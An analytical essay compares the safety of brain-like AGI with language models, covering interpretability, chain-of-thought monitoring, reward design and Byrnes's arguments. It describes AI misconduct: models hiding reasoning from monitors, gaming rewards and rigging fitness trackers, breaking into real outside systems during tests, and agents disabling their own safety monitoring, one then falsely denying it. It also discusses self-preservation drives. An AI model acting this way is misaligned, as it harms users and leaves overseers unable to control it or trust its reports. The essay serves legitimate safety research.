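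The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Forty years later, they are still working out how those connections produce the worm's behaviour, partly because the map doesn't show what each neuron does with the signals it receives. The builders of an artificial brain would have that information, which should make its behaviour easier to explain, but a machine with human-level abilities would be vastly larger than the worm's nervous system.

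Jonas and Kording mention the biologist Yuri Lazebnik's standard that people understand a system when they can fix a broken one. Monty's developers could probably meet this standard when Monty mistakes a mug for a can. To meet it for a machine's goals, they would have to find a bad goal, remove it and be confident that the machine hadn't stored the same goal in another form.

### Concepts that arrive without names

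Monty's graphs are easy to name partly because researchers supplied the names. In their 2025 tests, Leadholm and colleagues gave Monty each object's name and orientation during learning. However, they intend Monty to learn mainly without this information. Then a graph has no name, and Clay and colleagues use a separate list to match graphs to real objects. A researcher can show Monty a mug, see which graph gets the most evidence and label that graph "mug".

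This works for things that people can put in front of a sensor. A machine that learned about the whole world would also form ideas that nobody could present to it on demand, such as "my owner is about to find out". Byrnes compares these to unlabelled entries in a database of millions. The machine might also divide the world differently from people, so that some of its concepts had no good name in any human language. Correct labels could also go out of date as the machine kept learning.

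Engineers could benefit without labeling everything. A reliable alarm that went off when the machine thought about deceiving people would be very valuable by itself. But engineers would have to test the alarm on a machine that might have a reason to avoid setting it off. And, as with a child's lies, punishing the machine whenever the alarm went off might only teach it to deceive people using a concept the alarm didn't cover.

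### What neuroscientists could contribute

Some researchers think neuroscience can help with this problem. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay by a researcher who works on both neuroscience and AI, argues that neuroscience could help people verify that AI systems work as intended. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand complex networks of living cells, and people already use some of their methods on artificial networks.

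*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a study of what neuroscience could offer, is more cautious about these methods. Many of them exist to get the most out of noisy and incomplete recordings, which isn't a problem with software. Some of the most powerful are for recurrent systems, whose activity feeds back into itself, and many popular AI systems have no clear equivalent of this feedback. The study also suggests that AI researchers may already have adopted many of the useful ideas, and that neuroscientists might now gain more by borrowing from AI research.

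A machine modelled on the cortex would probably be recurrent, so the methods for recurrent systems might suit it better than they suit today's language models. This is the best reason in either work to think a brain-like design would be easier to inspect, but it is a modest one, because the same methods haven't yet explained how a brain forms and carries out a plan. According to The Transmitter's essay, scientists still know little about how people balance competing rewards or simulate other minds, and an inspector would need to understand both to work out a machine's motives.

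Both works mainly support studying the brain to understand AI. Even if all their arguments are right, a copy of the cortex could still be as hard to interpret as the original.

### Reasoning written in words

People can partly read the plans of language models, even though they understand few of the models' internal parts. Many models now write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and researchers call this text the chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) call it a unique opportunity for safety, because a person or another program can read the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. For example, a model asked to raise a bank balance might write that changing the figure on the bank's website would be quicker than finding customers. A monitor could then stop the model without understanding the numbers inside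 it.

A brain-like design wouldn't by itself give people written reasoning to read. Rats and monkeys have a cortex and plan without language, and people also do much of their thinking without words. Teachers could train the machine to talk and ask what it was planning. But answering is also an action, and the machine might choose its answer for the effect on the listener. A language model's written reasoning can mislead people too, but on hard problems the model often needs the text to reach its answer, which makes it harder to leave out the important steps.

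Written reasoning is already an imperfect safeguard. Korbak and colleagues say that monitoring it misses some misbehaviour, and warn that the safeguard may be fragile. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two abilities that would undermine it: solving hard problems without writing down the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning reveals.

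OpenAI found that models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what it writes. The researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested new models for the UK AI Security Institute and found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

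## Is a brain-like system more dangerous than a language model?

People can partly read a language model's reasoning, at least for now. This would matter less if they could trust a brain-like machine to have good goals, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave reasons to doubt that in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that AI built from partly understood brain mechanisms could turn out worse than either a faithful copy of a person's brain or a machine designed from first principles. He called such AI neuromorphic, which roughly means brain-like.

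### Bostrom's comparison

The argument comes to roughly four premises:

- A faithful emulation would inherit a person's values.
- Engineers could design an AI from first principles in a way that let them understand it and choose its goals.
- A neuromorphic AI would have neither advantage. Its builders might copy what makes people clever and leave out what makes them kind, and they would understand the result too poorly to give it other good goals.
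- Attempts at emulation would probably produce neuromorphic AI first, because a partial understanding of the brain is enough to build it.

Eth accepts this ranking in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) and would like emulations to arrive first. He recommends work on extremely small probes for recording from the brain, because he thinks emulation is unlikely without them. Bostrom expected the order to be hard to control. He wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, that emulation research would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before it produced even a "distorted human-ish mind".

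He also had doubts about emulations. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, he thought copying someone's values might take more detail than copying their ability to do a job. People are also often not very nice, and nobody knows how an emulation would behave once its owners started modifying it.

The premise about first principles has held up worst. Nobody designed what a language model learns, so the model is as messy as anything Bostrom feared. It also isn't a brain emulation, though it has learned from an enormous record of what people say and do. His ranking therefore doesn't settle how a brain-like machine compares with a language model, which shows some human behavior but produces it through a mechanism that isn't human.

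### Imitation and reward

Steven Byrnes thinks this difference determines which system is more dangerous. His chapter *The technical alignment problem*, revised in January 2026, describes a brain-like AGI as a system that learns by model-based reinforcement learning. It would learn to predict the world, consider possible plans and choose the ones whose predicted results scored well under an explicit reward function that its programmers had written.

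*Foom & Doom 2* (2025) asks what explains a system's successes, since random actions would almost never build a company or prove a theorem. A language model's answer usually works because a person might have written something similar. A brain-like AGI's action would work because it was part of a plan the machine expected to be rewarding.

During pretraining, if the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the language model more likely to produce "a" there. The model therefore learns to write like people directly from observing what they write. Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and points out that brains can't do it. Someone who hears a sentence learns to predict the sounds, but needs quite different commands to make their own mouth produce them. People do imitate each other, but only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because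 someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

Byrnes illustrates the consequence with a man called Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. An observer with no social instincts would learn that the queue leads to ice cream, and would join it only if he wanted some. Most people also feel a slight urge to do what others are doing, especially others they like. Training on enough descriptions of people in queues makes a language model describe people queuing, without it needing to want ice cream or to copy others.

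A brain-like system could have less human-like motives than a language model. Byrnes thinks a brain-like AGI would be closer in safety to MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, than to a chatbot. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he remarks that MuZero with a reward fixed at zero would keep making random moves forever and wouldn't "start fighting for justice". To care about anything, such a system would need a reward that made caring worthwhile, and nobody yet knows how to write the reward function behind human social instincts.

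Training a model to imitate human writing doesn't guarantee that it will behave well either. People write about cruelty, fraud and murderous robots, and Tice and colleagues' small models learned bad behavior from ordinary internet text. Byrnes accepts that language models can behave strangely in situations unlike their training. He claims only that they start with many human habits, including decent ones, which developers can then encourage. A brain-like AGI would start with random motives, and its developers would have to give it good ones before it became clever enough to protect whatever motives it had.

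The brain-like machine would also keep learning after its developers released it. Byrnes compares this to children who leave home and live for years in a distant city, where they often find that other habits suit them better. He suggests that designers "mostly forget about the childhood environment", because in the long run the machine's behaviour will depend on its reward function and on what works in the real world.

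New ideas could also change its motives. Byrnes imagines an AGI that has been scrupulously helpful for seven years and then reads a philosophy book that convinces it that everything has a mind. When it reinterprets its old values in light of this belief, it stops valuing human lives above rocks. The example is deliberately silly, but religious people who lose their faith face a similar problem with the goal of getting into heaven. A language model that kept learning would have this problem too.

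### How a reward can fail

All of this is more worrying because engineers could write the wrong reward, and even if they wrote the right one, the machine might learn a different goal from the one they rewarded.

A program can earn a reward without doing what its programmer wanted, which researchers call specification gaming. For example, one program learned to play Tetris, in which falling blocks eventually fill the screen and end the game. It avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely, although its programmer had wanted it to keep playing.

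The learner can also come to pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. A learner that plans ahead has to judge a plan before carrying it out, so it learns from experience to estimate the reward. This estimate, called the value function, guides its choices, but it may be wrong about a plan unlike anything the learner has tried.

Byrnes points out that the brain's innate rewards would score a highly addictive drug as very good, yet many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicts. Some people already addicted to opioids take naltrexone, which blocks the effect. Taking it is sensible, but an engineer who had written the brain's reward function would struggle to predict either choice from it. The first group avoids what scores highest, and the second alters the scoring to match what they would rather want. A machine could likewise avoid or alter a reward that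 its designers had chosen for good reasons. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

A perfect estimate of future reward wouldn't solve the problem. A machine that had one would predict the highest reward from breaking into its own reward system and setting the score as high as possible. Its designers would want it to dislike that plan, so they would want its estimate to be wrong in that case. Byrnes concludes that engineers should ask whether each change in the machine's desires brings those desires closer to what people intended, even when the change makes its predictions worse.

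### Rewards that users adjust

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning, have proposed a way to steer such systems. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience and relying much less on human data. The agents' rewards would come from things that computers can measure, such as profits, exam results and energy use.

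David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that a neural network assemble an agent's reward to suit the user's request, instead of giving the agent one fixed measure. For someone who wants to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the combination, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of learning. Silver said on DeepMind's podcast that a system with an overall goal of human well-being would notice if its paperclip production was causing distress and would change course. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers, and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

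Byrnes replied the same month in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agreed with the forecast about agents but thought the plan for steering them would fail. An agent rewarded for the user's steps could take their fitness tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, which would record far more steps than a person could walk. An agent told to help somebody learn Spanish over five years could steal money in case it became useful, or bribe the examiner.

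A user who found the tracker on the paint shaker would complain, and the network would give steps less weight. This would work well with a weak agent, and researchers already fix their mistakes this way. When a program playing a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points, they could turn it off, change the reward and start again. Byrnes expects this method to keep producing more impressive products until an agent can anticipate its programmers' corrections and plan around them, as a person packs lunch in case the cafeteria is closed.

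User satisfaction is no safer as the top-level goal, since the agent could get a good report by deceiving, drugging or threatening the user. Byrnes imagines a system that chooses the best mixture of a hundred measurements, and calls the range of possible rewards a "100-dimensional snake pit". A better way of choosing the mixture doesn't help if every mixture is dangerous when a very capable agent pursues it.

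One remedy would be to reward only short-term results, such as the user's fitness over the next hour. An agent would then have little reason to gather power for later, but it would also lose the ability to make long plans, which Silver and Sutton regard as a main benefit of the new approach. Silver and Sutton also regard it as an achievement when an agent finds strategies that people can't understand. Byrnes notes that other DeepMind researchers saw such strategies as a danger and were studying a method to discourage them at the same time.

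Byrnes's examples assume an agent with enough power to overrule its user, and they don't prove that every possible reward is unsafe. He thinks a good one probably exists, perhaps one that depends on what the agent thinks as well as what it does. But he is right that the proposal doesn't contain one. Work on such agents is going ahead anyway. Silver has left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence. *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post on his plans, reports a first funding round of about a billion dollars.

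### What the human case offers

Every person's brain uses something like reinforcement learning, and most people don't murder their neighbours even when they could get away with it. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts. Several researchers find it more encouraging than he does, because it shows that a brain-like system can be decent and might help them build another decent one.

In *LOVE in a Simbox Is All You Need* (2022), Jacob Cannell proposed finding the right design by experiment. Researchers would raise brain-like agents in simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing about computers and so have no reason to suspect they are being tested. The researchers would see how the agents treated each other, keep the designs that produced the most altruism, and repeat the process with variations. Altruism here could mean learning what others value, or increasing their ability to get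 what they want, whatever that may be.

This plan is better than just watching a young machine behave well, because an agent that doesn't know about its teachers can't fake good behavior for them. Researchers could also give one agent power over the others for a while and see how it treated them, which would be irresponsible with a real machine. The plan might work even if researchers don't fully understand human instincts.

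However, the agents would have to leave the simulation, or at least learn about the real world, before they could do most useful work. They would then discover that their world was artificial and that its makers had bred and discarded their predecessors. Their concern for other villagers might not extend to human beings. Selection could also favour agents that cooperated because their neighbours punished cheats, unless the tests removed that threat. If even one hint about the outside world reached the agents, the test results would be hard to trust.

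Shard theory offers a different reason for hope. In *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner argued that values grow out of many small learned impulses, or "shards", each tied to the situations in which reward strengthened it. A baby who tastes juice and finds it sweet becomes more likely to reach for it again. Other impulses form later around friends, honesty or a favourite game. By adulthood a person cares about these things for their own sake and may turn down a drug that would produce far more reward.

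Byrnes uses the same refusal as an example of something going wrong. Shard theorists think it shows that a learner doesn't automatically want its reward, so a rough reward might be enough if it strengthened the right impulses at the right time. Once an agent cared about people, it would have a reason to avoid experiences that might make it stop caring. They hope developers can learn to predict which training will produce which values.

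The babies in this account already have human rewards, including rewards for company and approval. Shard theory plausibly describes how such a child comes to value friendship, but it gives less reason to think that an agent rewarded for profits would do so. If Byrnes is right that learned desires fade when rewards stop supporting them, a machine that never stopped learning might also lose the good impulses it had formed. But people sometimes make great sacrifices to keep a promise for decades, and his view needs to explain that too. He would probably say that the pride they take in keeping it rewards them.

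Adam Marblestone wants to study the rewards directly. In his essay for Asterisk, he argues that AI researchers have made great progress on the structure of learning systems and their learning rules, but have neglected the signals that determine *what* the systems learn. He thinks researchers may be able to learn much about those signals from the brain.

One of Marblestone's examples is a young songbird, which memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Dopamine cells in its brain signal whether each note has come closer to the remembered song or moved further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress these corrections. Its reward therefore depends on a learned memory and on whether it is singing to a mate, which makes it much more sophisticated than a count of steps. Marblestone also cites a 2023 study of mouse brains, which found a disproportionate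 number of the brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He takes this as a sign that much of the brain's evolved detail is in the parts that steer learning.

If neuroscientists could discover how such circuits make people want to help each other, the discovery would be a natural fit for a brain-like AGI but might be much harder to apply to a language model. This is the best reason to think that brain-like designs could eventually be safer, but Marblestone warns against overstating it. He expects the research to require huge brain-mapping projects and more than a few years, and says that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not apply to a superintelligence.

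### Minai's lower standard

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that both sides may be asking for too much, because no generally intelligent agent can be perfectly safe. A useful robot in a nursing home would need to act without constant instruction, handle surprises, set its own subgoals and keep learning. Those abilities would also allow it to deceive, disobey and hurt people. He recommends aiming for "bounded alignment", in which almost everyone finds the agent's behaviour acceptable almost all the time, which is all people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

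He prefers more natural designs for reaching this standard. An agent with drives and ways of thinking closer to an animal's would be easier for people to understand and correct, and it could learn values in stages as its abilities grew. He compares current language models to adults raised by wolves, whom trainers then try to civilise. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people wrote most of the text the models learned from.

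Minai is right that demanding perfection doesn't help anyone choose a design, since every useful design would fail. But the human standard is tolerable partly because one person can do only limited harm, and Minai expects millions or billions of agents. If a million of them each made a hundred important decisions a day, and 99.99 percent were acceptable, 10,000 a day would still be unacceptable. If an agent were powerful enough, a single unacceptable decision could cause a catastrophe.

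His preference for natural drives also has a drawback. He thinks any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation, and that drives such as dominance-seeking grow out of it. Hawkins wanted to leave these drives out. A machine with them might be easier to understand, much as people understand why a cornered animal bites, but that wouldn't make it easier to switch off.

### Language models as the standard of comparison

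Byrnes's comparison favours language models only to the extent that they still behave like the people they imitate. Developers now also train the models heavily by reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing programs that have to pass a test. This training rewards a model for succeeding, but also for any cheating that the check doesn't catch.

Byrnes divides what a model might do after pretraining into three groups: friendly behaviour that stays friendly, friendly behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, including rudeness and nonsense. When developers train a model to please people, they mostly remove the rudeness and nonsense. They can't tell the two kinds of friendliness apart, so the ratio between them stays about the same. The ratio is good because the model was pretrained on internet text. Training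 for success then encourages whatever works, which he expects to favour betrayal. He drew these proportions to illustrate his argument and didn't measure them.

He still thought in 2025 that imitation accounted for nearly all of a model's ability. He made up an example in which the chance of a correct proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before training, 0.1 percent after pretraining, 1 percent after training to please people, and 30 percent after training on checkable tasks. Pretraining improves the chance by a factor of 10⁴⁷ and later training by a factor of 300, so pretraining accounts for about 95 percent of the improvement on a logarithmic scale.

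But this calculation is a poor guide to safety. The later training takes a proof that appears once in a thousand attempts and makes it appear in almost a third of them. It could also make a rare habit of cheating much more common, even though the model first learned the habit from human text. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) also told Byrnes that reinforcement learning made up a growing share of training, which ought to make him less certain about where the models' abilities came from.

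Developers have documented serious misbehaviour by language models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Cannell's plan depends on agents that take a simulation for reality, whereas these models took reality for a simulation.

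That October, OpenAI described a more troubling pair of cases, which ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. Two agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the cause might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

These incidents don't show how much reinforcement learning is to blame. They do count against Byrnes's April 2025 prediction that companies would correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 model in the very near future without any new ideas. Individual faults may have been easy to fix, but dishonesty was still appearing eighteen months later. Even if a brain-like AGI were safer than today's language models, it could still be dangerous.

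Byrnes's answer, in his 2026 essay, doesn't depend on language models remaining imitators. He argues that if they do, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and somebody will build superintelligence another way. If developers push them further, he argues, they will have to make the models pursue results, and the models will become ruthless too. He expects a different design to prevail but says this hardly matters for his argument.

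The weak point in Byrnes's argument is his assumption that imitation can't take a system far beyond its examples. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 suggests that current training already goes well past copying. But Byrnes imagines a harder test, in which people seal millions of language models in a box, with a virtual world to live in, for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented writing, science and industry. Byrnes thinks the models would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, that only a method based on results would work for long, and that the influence of human text would gradually fade.

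Byrnes's critic in the comments replied that people also invent things, so a model that imitated people well enough would imitate how they learn and invent, and might do so with human scruples. The critic asked whether adults who could remember only the past hour might still invent almost anything by taking obsessive notes. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying mathematics, but can't imitate the process of learning well enough to apply it to a completely new subject. Neither could point to an experiment that settles this.

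### What each side would have to show

Byrnes's argument that brain-like AGI is more dangerous than a language model depends on two assumptions. The first is that its builders would reward it mainly for outward results and give it little human behaviour to imitate. If they mixed in imitation, as Ryan Greenblatt expects, the machine might acquire some of a language model's human habits along with its abilities. The second is that language models will keep those habits as developers add more reinforcement learning. If they don't, Byrnes may still be right that brain-like AGI is dangerous, but language models would not be a safer alternative.

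Supporters of brain-like designs would need a reward function that makes a machine care about people, and evidence that this concern lasts as the machine keeps learning and becomes more powerful than people. The evidence could come from neuroscience or from Cannell's simulated worlds. Developers would then have to use that reward function even if a cruder one produced a profitable machine sooner. The reward function would also have to make the machine safer than people could make a language model with the same abilities.

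At the moment Byrnes has the stronger case. Language models, for all their failures, have given developers a large supply of human conduct to work with, and nobody has a comparable starting point for a brain-like machine. But whether his case remains stronger depends on what developers do next. Every increase in training for success brings language models a little closer to the kind of system he fears, and a good theory of human kindness would help brain-like designs most.
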